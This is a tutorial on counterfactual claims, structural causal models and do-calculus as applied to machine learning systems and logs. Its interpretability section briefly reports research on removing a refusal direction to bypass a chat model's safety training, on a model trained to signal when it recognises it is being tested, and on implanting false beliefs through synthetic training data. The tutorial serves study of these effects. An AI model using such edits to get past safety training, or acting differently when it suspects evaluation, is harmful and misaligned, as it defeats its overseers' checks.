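# How to check counterfactual claims about interventions in machine learning systems

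## Structural causal models and what a counterfactual claim means

A counterfactual claim about a machine learning system is a claim about what the system would have done if something had been different. Engineers make such claims when they debug a model, auditors when they judge one, and researchers whenever they write that some part of a network is responsible for some behaviour. Here are four invented ones, about a prompt, an activation (a number that a network computes internally on the way from input to output), a training dataset and a deployment decision:

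- Had the user left out the word "urgent", the assistant would have asked for confirmation before sending the email.
- Had this one activation been zero, the model would have answered "Rome" instead of "Paris".
- Had the developer trained the model without a certain archive of forum posts, it would have scored four points lower on an algebra test.
- Had the company kept its old chatbot running through March, fewer customers would have cancelled.

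These claims have the same grammatical form, but they differ greatly in how well they can be checked. Anyone with the model's weights can test the shorter prompt or the zeroed activation in seconds. Testing the dataset claim requires another training run, and the claim about March can't be tested directly because nobody can rerun that month.

Counterfactual claims need an exact meaning before anyone can test them. The most widely used way to define them comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators, who built on equations that econometricians used in the 1940s.

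### The model and the intervention

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, a function that sets each one from its causes, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write it as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩, where U is the set of background factors, P(U) is their distribution, V is the set of variables of interest, and F contains one function for each variable in V. Each function has the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes within the model (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background factors that affect it. The arrow means that changing something on the right can change the variable on the left, but not the reverse.

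Take a toy case. Someone puts a set of questions to a language model, and a coin flip decides whether each prompt includes a worked example. X is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Y is the grade that the answer earns, and the function for Y is

Y = 2X + U.

U is everything else that affects the grade, such as the question's difficulty, the random choice of words, and the grader's mood. U averages 1 over the whole set of questions.

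The unit is the single case that a claim is about, such as one forward pass (one computation from input to output), one user request or one training run. Formally, a unit is one setting of all the background factors. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that no variable causes itself through a loop. Under that assumption, the setting fixes the value of every variable in the model, and the only randomness is in which unit occurs.

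The definition so far does not require the background factors to be independent of one another. Some authors add that requirement, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that researchers use the name "SCM" for both versions. Assuming independence amounts to assuming that there are no unmodelled confounders. A confounder is a factor that affects both X and Y and so makes their association misleading.

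An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function that determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is the reported sum and Y is the difference between the two numbers rolled. If an honest observer reports a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. Under do(X = 2), the observer reports 2 whatever the dice show, so the report is no longer evidence about the dice and the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

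That an intervention leaves every other function unchanged is an assumption about the world, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy. For example, giving a patient a drug may also change how the patient behaves or how the clinic records the outcome, and then the old function for the outcome no longer applies.

Statisticians mostly use a different notation, called potential outcomes. Each unit has a value Y(1), its outcome under treatment, and a value Y(0), its outcome without treatment. In the toy case, Y(1) = 2 + U and Y(0) = U. Fixing X in an SCM and evaluating the function gives the potential outcomes. Wang and colleagues also describe the reverse conversion, in which the background factor is the complete list of a unit's potential outcomes and the function picks the entry that matches X. The two notations are equivalent for stating a claim.

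Consistency, the condition that connects potential outcomes to data, means that if a unit received treatment a, its observed outcome is Y(a). This condition fails when the treatment is vague. The standard example is "the effect of obesity on heart disease". People can reach a lower body mass index in many ways, which need not have the same effect on the heart, so there is no single Y(not obese).

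### Three levels of question

With the do-operator in hand, one can separate three kinds of question about the worked-example prompts.

- Associational: what grades go with prompts that contain a worked example? This is P(y | x), and logs are enough to answer it.
- Interventional: what grades would we get if we put a worked example into every prompt? This is P(y | do(x)).
- Counterfactual: this prompt had a worked example and the answer earned a 5, so what would it have earned without one? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′), where yₓ is the outcome under an intervention and x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

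Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, states that answering a question at one of these levels requires information from the same level or a higher one. This information includes assumptions, which is why causal inference from observational data is sometimes possible. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels stay distinct in almost every SCM.

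Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical model in which the three levels seem to lead to contradictory advice about one drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients nearly always show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see that symptom. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

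The drug lowers overall survival: only 25% of patients would survive if everyone were given it, compared with 40% if nobody were. It appears to help in the hospital's records, where 74% of treated patients survive compared with 32% of untreated patients, because resistance is a confounder. Resistance leads to treatment, through the symptom, and also to survival.

We can also ask what would have happened to particular patients. Of those who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. Of those who went untreated and survived, about 89% would have died had they taken it. Giving everyone the drug would therefore be disastrous, but the doctors chose well when they withheld it, which we could not have learned from the average effects alone.

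Wang and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook. Somebody offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, since either call wins half the time. The counterfactual effect, given that you called heads and lost, is $10,000. Both numbers are correct, but the first is useful for deciding how to call the next flip, while the second is what this particular call cost you. I suspect many arguments about what "would have happened" with an AI system arise because one person means the interventional effect and the other means the counterfactual effect.

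### Evaluating a counterfactual in three steps

Given a full SCM, a counterfactual can be computed mechanically in three steps, which Pearl (2013) calls abduction, action and prediction in *Structural counterfactuals*. Suppose that in the toy case one prompt contained the worked example (X = 1) and the answer earned a grade of Y = 5. What grade would the answer have earned without the example?

1. Infer the background factors from the observations. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3 for this unit.
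2. Intervene. Replace whatever set X with the constant 0.
3. Recompute, keeping the U from step 1. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

So without the worked example, this prompt's grade would have been 3. The average grade under do(X = 0) is 1, because U averages 1 over all the questions and 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. Someone who removes the worked example from every prompt and reports a mean grade of 1 has measured that average correctly, but has not answered the question about this prompt. The two results differ because the observed grade of 5 is evidence that this question was easy or that the sampling went well, and either would have raised the grade with or without the example.

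Observations usually leave several possible settings of the background factors. Step 1 then gives a probability for each one, and steps 2 and 3 run on all of them. The 2% figure for the drug comes from this calculation. A patient who went untreated and died was either a resistant patient who was unlucky or a non-resistant patient who died as most of them do. Across the whole population, the first case has probability 0.0105 and the second 0.4725. The drug would have saved only the resistant patient, so the probability that it would have saved a patient who died untreated is 0.0105 / (0.0105 + 0.4725), or about 0.022.

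The first two steps need to stay separate, because treating "X was 0" as one more piece of evidence can give the wrong answer to a counterfactual question. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, because Kennedy is dead and somebody shot him. But few people accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To evaluate the first sentence, we add a supposition to what we know and keep the death fixed. To evaluate the second, we change what Oswald did and let later events play out again, so Kennedy may not die. People can make the same mistake when reading system logs. If the user got no answer, it may be obvious that "if the safety filter didn't block this request, something else did", but that doesn't support the claim that something else would have blocked the request with the filter off.

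### When nobody has the functions

The arithmetic above was easy because the equation was given. Usually it isn't, and we have to work from outcomes. We then face what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that we can't observe the outcome for any one unit both with and without treatment. The effect on that unit is the difference between those two outcomes, so we can never observe it.

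Holland's two examples explain why he stresses the word "observe". If a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, we can never observe the score that child would have got after a year on the standard programme. Someone who flicks a light switch on and then off sees the same room at two different moments. Treating what they see as both outcomes for the room assumes that its response does not depend on when the switch is flicked (temporal stability) and that the earlier flick does not affect the later response (causal transience). These assumptions would be implausible if the light had been flickering by itself all morning.

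You can usually check a counterfactual claim about a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights no longer change, by running the model again with one thing changed. This is much harder for a training run that took months, because you would have to repeat the training.

When repeated trials of one unit aren't possible, Holland's other main approach is to estimate the average effect over many units. If researchers assign the treatment at random, the difference between the two groups' means estimates the average causal effect. For the worked-example prompts, that would be 3 − 1 = 2. Applying this average to a single prompt requires the further assumption of constant effect, which is that the treatment adds the same amount for every unit. Under this assumption, the prompt that earned a 5 would have earned 5 − 2 = 3 without the example, the same answer as before. The assumption was already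 built into the equation Y = 2X + U. Researchers can partly check it by estimating the effect separately in several subgroups. If the estimates really differ, the effect is not constant, but even if they agree, it could still vary from unit to unit within each subgroup.

A quantity is identifiable if the stated data and assumptions are enough to determine it, meaning that only one value is compatible with them. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) defines identifiability over a class of models, requiring that the quantity be uniquely computable from the given information in every model in the class. You can show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy all the assumptions and agree on all the data but give different values for the quantity.

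A company's logs show that its assistant refuses a request exactly when a filter has flagged it, which happens for half of all requests. In one causal model of the system, the flag triggers the refusal. In another, the filter and the assistant react separately to the same words in the request, and the flag has no effect on the assistant. Both models imply identical logs, but switching off the filter would stop the refusals only in the first. The effect of switching it off is therefore not identifiable from the logs.

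Collecting ten times as many logs would not help, because identifiability concerns what one could conclude from unlimited data. Uncertainty from small samples is a separate problem. An experiment (switching the filter off for a day) would help, and so would a defensible assumption, such as an engineer's knowledge that the code that decides on refusals reads only the flag. The do-calculus is a set of rules for working out when assumptions about which variables affect which are enough to answer an interventional question. Counterfactual questions are harder because of Holland's problem. As Shpitser and Pearl put it, the evidence and the hypothetical action can contradict each other, and no experiment can both give one person a treatment and withhold it. Even the results of every possible experiment may therefore not determine the answer.

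### Closest possible worlds

The main alternative to Pearl's theory of counterfactuals is an earlier one by the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973, Lewis proposed that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some possible world where both A and C hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. If A is impossible, he counts the claim as trivially true. Otherwise, its truth depends on how "closer" is defined.

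The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains Lewis's answer with an example. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked it, she would not have eaten it. The closest world in which she does not crack it matches ours until just before eight, when a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, stops her. A world in which she does not crack the egg but everything matches ours from two minutes past eight onwards is further away, because it needs separate miracles to produce the egg in the pan, the empty shell in the bin and Gretta's memory of cracking it.

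An intervention in a structural causal model sets a variable directly and leaves its causes unchanged. This plays much the same role as the small miracle in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, and the two theories often agree. Neither allows what Lewis called backtracking, which is reasoning from a changed event to a changed past. For example, if we zero an activation, we can't conclude that the prompt must have been different.

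The practical advantage of an SCM over the idea of "closeness" is that it gives a procedure for calculating the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), similarity theories were not originally meant to settle which particular counterfactuals are true, and attempts to use them that way have been heavily criticized. A well-known problem case is "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." A world where he presses it and nothing happens, because someone had disconnected the switch, is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl replies that disconnecting the switch is not part of the smallest change that gets the button pressed. Replacing only the function for the button leaves the wiring intact, so war follows.

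That reply works only if we already know the SCM's functions. On one common reading, each equation is shorthand for a batch of counterfactuals ("if X were 0, Y would be U; if X were 1, Y would be 2 + U"). The model then computes new counterfactuals from old ones, and someone must justify the old ones. Pearl prefers to treat the equations as descriptions of basic mechanisms, but those descriptions also need justification. A neural network's code and weights supply the functions, but for a model of the customers who cancelled in March, an analyst has to propose and defend them.

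The modeler also has to choose the variables, and no single choice is uniquely correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken anyway, so a model containing only her throw and the bottle shows no dependence between them. An investigator using that model might conclude that her rock played no part in breaking the bottle. But if the model also includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, and that variable is held at its actual value (it doesn't hit), the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw.

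## Writing a claim so that a test could refute it

A typical claim in research on the inner workings of language models is "This direction makes the model refuse." At each layer, a model's activations form a list of numbers. A direction is another list of the same length, which a researcher can add to the activations or remove from them. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one such direction bypasses a chat model's safety training, and that adding it makes the model refuse.

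Those experiments were definite, but the sentence is too vague to test. If you add the direction and the model still answers, a defender can say that you chose the wrong layer, too small a dose or the wrong kind of prompt, and the sentence doesn't rule that out. A checkable claim needs six fields, filled in here with invented details.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or population | The single case, or the set of cases and how you drew them | 500 harmless requests, drawn at random from a named dataset |
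| Intervention | The exact change, its place and its size | Add direction v to the layer-14 activations at every token, at strength 1 |
| Comparison | The run or runs without that change | The same requests with a random direction of equal length added |
| What stays fixed | Everything that must not differ between the two | Weights, system prompt, sampling settings and random seeds |
| Outcome measure | What you count, and who or what does the counting | Share of answers that a named judge model labels as refusals |
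| Refuting result | The finding that would make you withdraw the claim | Refusals rise by less than 30 percentage points |

The comparison with a random direction is needed because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. It shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. The 30-point threshold is arbitrary, but the test requires choosing it before seeing the results.

The intervention field should also state how the direction was computed, because "the refusal direction" could mean any of several directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes two, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model refuses. Adding either can make a model refuse harmless instructions, but in another task they change its behaviour in opposite ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction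 for each of 11 kinds of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

### One sentence, three claims

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about the internals of models by the three levels of causal question, using refusal as its running example. We can use these levels to turn the vague sentence into three claims.

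- Associational: "On held-out requests from this dataset, a simple classifier that reads the layer-14 activations predicts whether the model will refuse with at least 90% accuracy, when always guessing the commoner outcome would score 60%." If this holds, you may say that refusal is decodable from layer 14. You may not say that the model computes refusal there, or that it uses the information at all.
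- Interventional: "Over these 500 harmless requests, adding v at layer 14 raises the refusal rate by at least 30 points more than adding a random direction does." This licenses the conclusion that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that v is the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).
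- Counterfactual: "The model complied with this particular jailbreak prompt. Had v been added at layer 14, with the weights, prompt and random seed unchanged, it would have refused." This supports a conclusion about that one run. Extending it to other prompts takes a further argument about how those prompts resemble this one.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. An intervention can raise the average by 30 points and still have no effect on the jailbreak prompt you care about. Being able to decode a property is also a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and co-authors in which a classifier's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it.

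Joshi and colleagues are stricter than the example above about what counts as a counterfactual claim. They hold that most activation edits support only interventional claims, because the researcher performs the "action" step without first inferring the background factors. But someone who has a frozen model's weights, prompt and random seed already has those factors, so they can answer a counterfactual question about an activation by rerunning the model. The warning applies more strongly to claims about things that don't appear in the code, such as beliefs.

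They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind each. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, with human oversight. The scheme counted "is decodable from" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Under this scheme, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% if some of these phrases are mere convention, and when seven language models repeated the coding from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. It also describes only how readers might interpret the wording, and a loosely worded paper can still have sound results.

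The vocabulary for these claims is ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues, for example, place "encodes" at the counterfactual level in their annotation rules but at the associational level in their checklist for other researchers. It is safer to replace the word with a description of the measurement.

### Antecedents that can come about in several ways

The antecedent of a counterfactual claim is the "had X been different" part. Some antecedents describe a state without specifying how it comes about, and the outcome may depend on how. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A patient can reach a medium total with medium amounts of both, or with high LDL and low HDL, and the risks differ. There is therefore no single answer to what would have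 happened if this patient's total cholesterol had been medium, and even a trial with no confounding or random error would not supply one.

"Had the model not believed X" has the same defect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that it is being tested. They then tried several ways of making it think it was not being tested. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign on exam questions (MMLU), reasoning problems (BBH) and real user conversations (WildChat).

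| Condition | MMLU | BBH | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.7 | 63.2 | 14.8 |
| System prompt describes the setting as deployment | 98.3 | 61.0 | 7.6 |
| Activations pushed towards "deployment" | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| System prompt states that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Whether the model would have left out the sign on an MMLU question had it not believed that this was a test depends on what "not believing" means. The model almost always left out the sign after reading a sentence denying that this was a test, but almost never after reading that it was in deployment. Donnelly and colleagues point out that deployment and evaluation do not exclude each other, so the model may have accepted the deployment message and still suspected a test. The flat denial may also work partly as an instruction to omit the sign, without changing what the model recognises. The percentages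 can't separate these explanations. The claim "Had the system prompt contained this sentence, the sign would have been absent" avoids the problem, because anyone can add the sentence and check whether the sign appears.

Beliefs about ordinary facts behave similarly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They used a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on synthetic documents that treat the falsehood as true. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but the weight edit mostly failed to do so. When challenged, the prompted model often gave up the belief, while the document-trained model usually kept it. Even one method can give mixed results.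 A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A researcher can settle what a term means by defining it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) state that a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it believes it. They score an answer as belief only if it follows the fact and never cites the prompt as the source. This makes the outcome measurable, but the claim still has to name the method. Their technique trains one model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. It nearly matches separate document training on some questions about a fact's consequences, but does worse when a user pushes back.

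Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether every causal claim must say how the intervention is carried out, with obesity as the standard example of a vague treatment. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who call the outcome under a body mass index of 20 "too vague a concept". Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, disagrees. On his account, do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal, hypothetical change to the body itself, whatever diet or exercise might have produced it. He compares obesity to air pressure. You can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride.

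Pearl's defence works for a variable that has definite values and known mechanisms that respond to it. An activation qualifies because it affects the rest of the network only through its value, however that value was produced. Beliefs don't yet meet this standard, since there is no agreement on which internal states count as holding a given belief. Pearl accepts that an antecedent such as "had we painted the wall red or blue" yields a range of answers, and "had the model not believed X" is closer to that case.

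### Are causal variables chosen or discovered?

Dong treats the choice of causal variables as a practical one that depends on the aim of the study. Total cholesterol, for example, is a poor variable for studying heart disease but may be a good one for some other outcome. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to recover causal variables from raw data, often assume instead that a true set of underlying variables produced the data, and they study when an algorithm can recover it. If beliefs were likewise variables already present in a network, researchers could hope to find the right one and intervene on it directly.

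Joshi and colleagues take a position in between. They compare underlying variables to coordinates, since Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same shape and neither set is the true one. Researchers discover the structure that all equally good descriptions share, and how much they can discover depends on what they can do to the system. For example, someone who can only look at and weigh two iron filings can't tell that one is magnetised, but someone with a magnet can.

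The disagreement affects what to do when a label is in doubt. Suppose a researcher finds an "honesty" direction by comparing honest with dishonest answers, but the honest ones are also more formal, so "formality" fits the direction just as well. Someone who thinks the variable is there to be discovered will look for examples that separate honesty from formality, while someone who thinks it is chosen will first want agreement on what counts as honest. Both need the examples, the labelling instructions and a sample of labels that people have checked, so these belong with the claim. The prediction that adding the direction raises a given score by a given amount can be tested without settling the dispute.

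### Stating the assumptions

A claim with all six fields filled can pass its test and still be wrong about the cause. Activation patching, for example, copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. If we treat a large change as evidence of how the model normally produces the output, we assume that the patch did not switch on a pathway that is usually dormant. We can't check this assumption from the size of the change, because a dormant pathway could produce a large change too.

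In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) call such conditions identification assumptions and check whether interpretability papers state them. None of the 10 papers in their main audit had a dedicated section for them, though 6 discussed them in part. In 5 papers, a validation score, such as how faithfully a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, fully replaced a statement of assumptions, and in 3 more it partly did. The other 2 kept the score and the assumptions separate, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

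Lin and Liu picked the 10 papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so we can't infer from the counts how common the practice is across the field. In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They again found no dedicated sections, but an abstract would rarely reveal one, so this is weak evidence about the papers' main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

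The norm they propose does not depend on those counts. It asks authors to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to single out the cause.
3. List the assumptions by number in the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
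5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this to a well-known 2023 study of the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to identify which person in a sentence receives something. The paper would have had to state that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the score it used captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

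A stated assumption tells an engineer what to check before deployment and what failure to expect if the assumption does not hold. Many engineers would object that a method that works doesn't need one. Steering induces refusal, classifiers predict sentiment, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested cases may not carry over. Edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers can fail on new kinds of data.

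That reply is convincing when a claim extends beyond the tested cases, as most safety claims do, but less convincing when the claim is narrow. If a company claims only that a monitor caught 95% of the violations in last month's traffic, a properly labelled random sample of that traffic is enough to test the claim, even if nobody knows why the monitor works. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance.

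## Estimating an intervention's effect from records with do-calculus

A company's assistant has answered requests for months. Its router, which decides how to handle each request, turned on extended reasoning for some of them, so the model wrote out long working before answering. The company wants to know what share of all these requests would have succeeded with reasoning always on, and what share with it always off. It could rerun the stored prompts, but it can't bring back the users who accepted or rejected the answers, so it has to work from the logs.

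Suppose the logs hold 1,000 requests, half of them hard (the numbers are invented).

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests that succeeded | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Easy requests that succeeded | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All requests that succeeded | 335 of 500 (67%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Requests handled with reasoning have a higher success rate than those handled without it among both hard and easy requests, but a lower success rate overall. Difficulty is a confounder because the router turned reasoning on for 80% of hard requests and only 20% of easy ones. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in routing between models, where the raw logs make the larger model look worse if the router sends it harder queries.

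Splitting the records by difficulty fixes the problem here, but the right variable to split by isn't always obvious. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) looked at the second advert on Bing's search pages. Users clicked it on 7.5% of pages where the system expected many clicks on the top advert, and on 6.2% of the other pages. When they split the pages by the second advert's own predicted click rate, the order reversed in both halves (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). They warn that a confounder nobody had considered could reverse the conclusion again.

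### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which, without giving the equations. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to every variable whose function uses it. In the routing example, difficulty (D) affects reasoning (R) and success (S), and reasoning affects success, so the arrows are D → R, D → S and R → S. A two-headed arrow between two variables marks a hidden common cause.

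As Pearl (2010) explains in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, each arrow missing from a causal diagram is an assumption that one variable has no direct influence on another, whereas an arrow that is present only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero.

You can use a test called d-separation to find which variables in a graph must be statistically independent. You check every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, to see whether something blocks it.

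- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), association flows between A and C. Holding B fixed, by comparing only cases with the same B, blocks it.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is already blocked. Holding B or one of its effects fixed opens it.

Holding a collider fixed can make independent variables dependent. For example, two coin flips are independent, but if you learn that at least one came up tails, a head on one coin means a tail on the other. If the variables you hold fixed block every path between A and C, then A and C are d-separated given those variables. The graph then implies that A and C are independent among cases where those variables have the same values.

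To find the effect of reasoning on success, we want to keep the path R → S and block the "back-door" path R ← D → S. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into R. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that R affects. Difficulty meets this criterion, but answer length doesn't because reasoning changes it, and comparing only answers of equal length could hide part of reasoning's effect.

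### The three rules

The three rules of do-calculus rewrite expressions that contain do(·). The aim is to reach an expression without any do, which an analyst can then estimate from logs. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states them for any separate sets of variables X, Y, Z and W:

- Rule 1, dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X.
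- Rule 2, swapping an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3, dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W (they have no directed path to it).

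Deleting the arrows into X represents the intervention, since X no longer responds to its usual causes. Rule 2 also deletes the arrows out of Z, which leaves only the back-door paths between Z and Y. If those are all blocked, observing Z = z and setting Z to z give the same distribution for Y.

Three steps now give the effect of reasoning:

1. Split by difficulty, using ordinary probability: P(s | do(r)) = Σ_d P(s | do(r), d) P(d | do(r)).
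2. Apply Rule 3 to replace P(d | do(r)) with P(d). With the arrow into R deleted, the only path from R to D runs through the collider S. In plain terms, switching reasoning on doesn't make a request harder.
3. Apply Rule 2 to replace P(s | do(r), d) with P(s | r, d). With the arrow out of R deleted, the only path left is R ← D → S, and D blocks it.

The result is the adjustment formula:

P(s | do(r)) = Σ_d P(s | r, d) P(d).

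The adjustment formula weights the success rate within each level of difficulty by how common that level is among all requests. With reasoning always on, the success rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. With it always off, the rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. So reasoning raises success by 12.5 percentage points, although without the adjustment it appears to lower success by 13. These rates are averages, so they don't establish whether a particular failed request would have succeeded with the other setting.

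The rules can also produce formulas very different from simple adjustment. Suppose a hidden factor affects both X and Y, but X affects Y only through a recorded variable M that the hidden factor does not directly affect. An analyst can then use front-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y separately and combines them.

Sometimes no sequence of rules removes the do-operator. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, prove that the effect is then not identifiable from the graph and the observed data, and Shpitser and Pearl proved the same separately. Identifying the effect would require further assumptions, for example that the equations are linear.

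The simplest case in which records can't determine X's effect on Y is when the two share a hidden common cause and nothing else is recorded. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph that imply identical data, although the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other. In both models, X always matches the hidden factor unless someone intervenes. The models differ only in the value Y takes when X and the hidden factor don't match, and the records contain no such case.

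Whether do-calculus is complete also depends on the form of the data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that it is complete when one table records all the observed variables together, but shows that it can be incomplete when the data come in separate partial tables. In the paper's example, three tables each cover two of four variables. An analyst can use them to find the joint distribution of two variables that never share a table by solving linear equations, but no sequence of do-calculus rules and standard probability steps will produce it. A company could have this problem if its teams keep separate logs that nobody can match up request by request.

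### Reweighting the logs

Inverse propensity weighting is another way to estimate the same effect. The propensity is the probability that the system would choose the treatment it did, given the information it had about the request. The method weights each logged outcome by one divided by that probability, so a request that received an unusual treatment also represents similar requests that didn't.

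In the example, each hard request with reasoning gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each easy one gets 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted successes are 240 × 1.25 + 95 × 5 = 775, which is 77.5% of the 1,000 requests. Without reasoning, they are 40 × 5 + 360 × 1.25 = 650, or 65%. These results match those from the adjustment formula because multiplying and dividing each of its terms by P(r | d) gives the weighted version.

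Researchers use this method for off-policy evaluation, estimating how a new decision rule would have performed from the logs of an old one. Bottou and colleagues used it to estimate how Bing's advert system would have performed under changes that nobody had made. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes its use for language models and a "self-normalised" variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. This usually makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias.

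Both adjustment and weighting need positivity, which means that every option must have had some chance of being chosen for every kind of request. Suppose the router had always turned reasoning on for hard requests. The logs would contain no hard requests with reasoning off, so the success rate with reasoning always off could be anything from 45% (if all the hard requests had failed) to 95% (if all had succeeded). More logs from the same router wouldn't narrow that range.

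Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If the router had turned reasoning on for 1% of easy requests instead of 20%, about five requests would each have a weight of 100, and one extra failure among them would lower the estimate by 10 points. The standard error of the plain weighted estimate for "always on" would rise from about 5 points to about 22, and restoring the old precision would take 22 times as many requests. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) warn more generally in *Computational Identifiability* that proof that an effect is identifiable may be little guide to whether an analyst can estimate it from the available data.

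Positivity is especially hard to satisfy for agents because their actions are free text. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out that the old model gave almost no probability to most of the actions a new one would take. Replaying the new model on the logged steps doesn't solve this, because after its first different action the agent would have faced situations that the logs don't contain.

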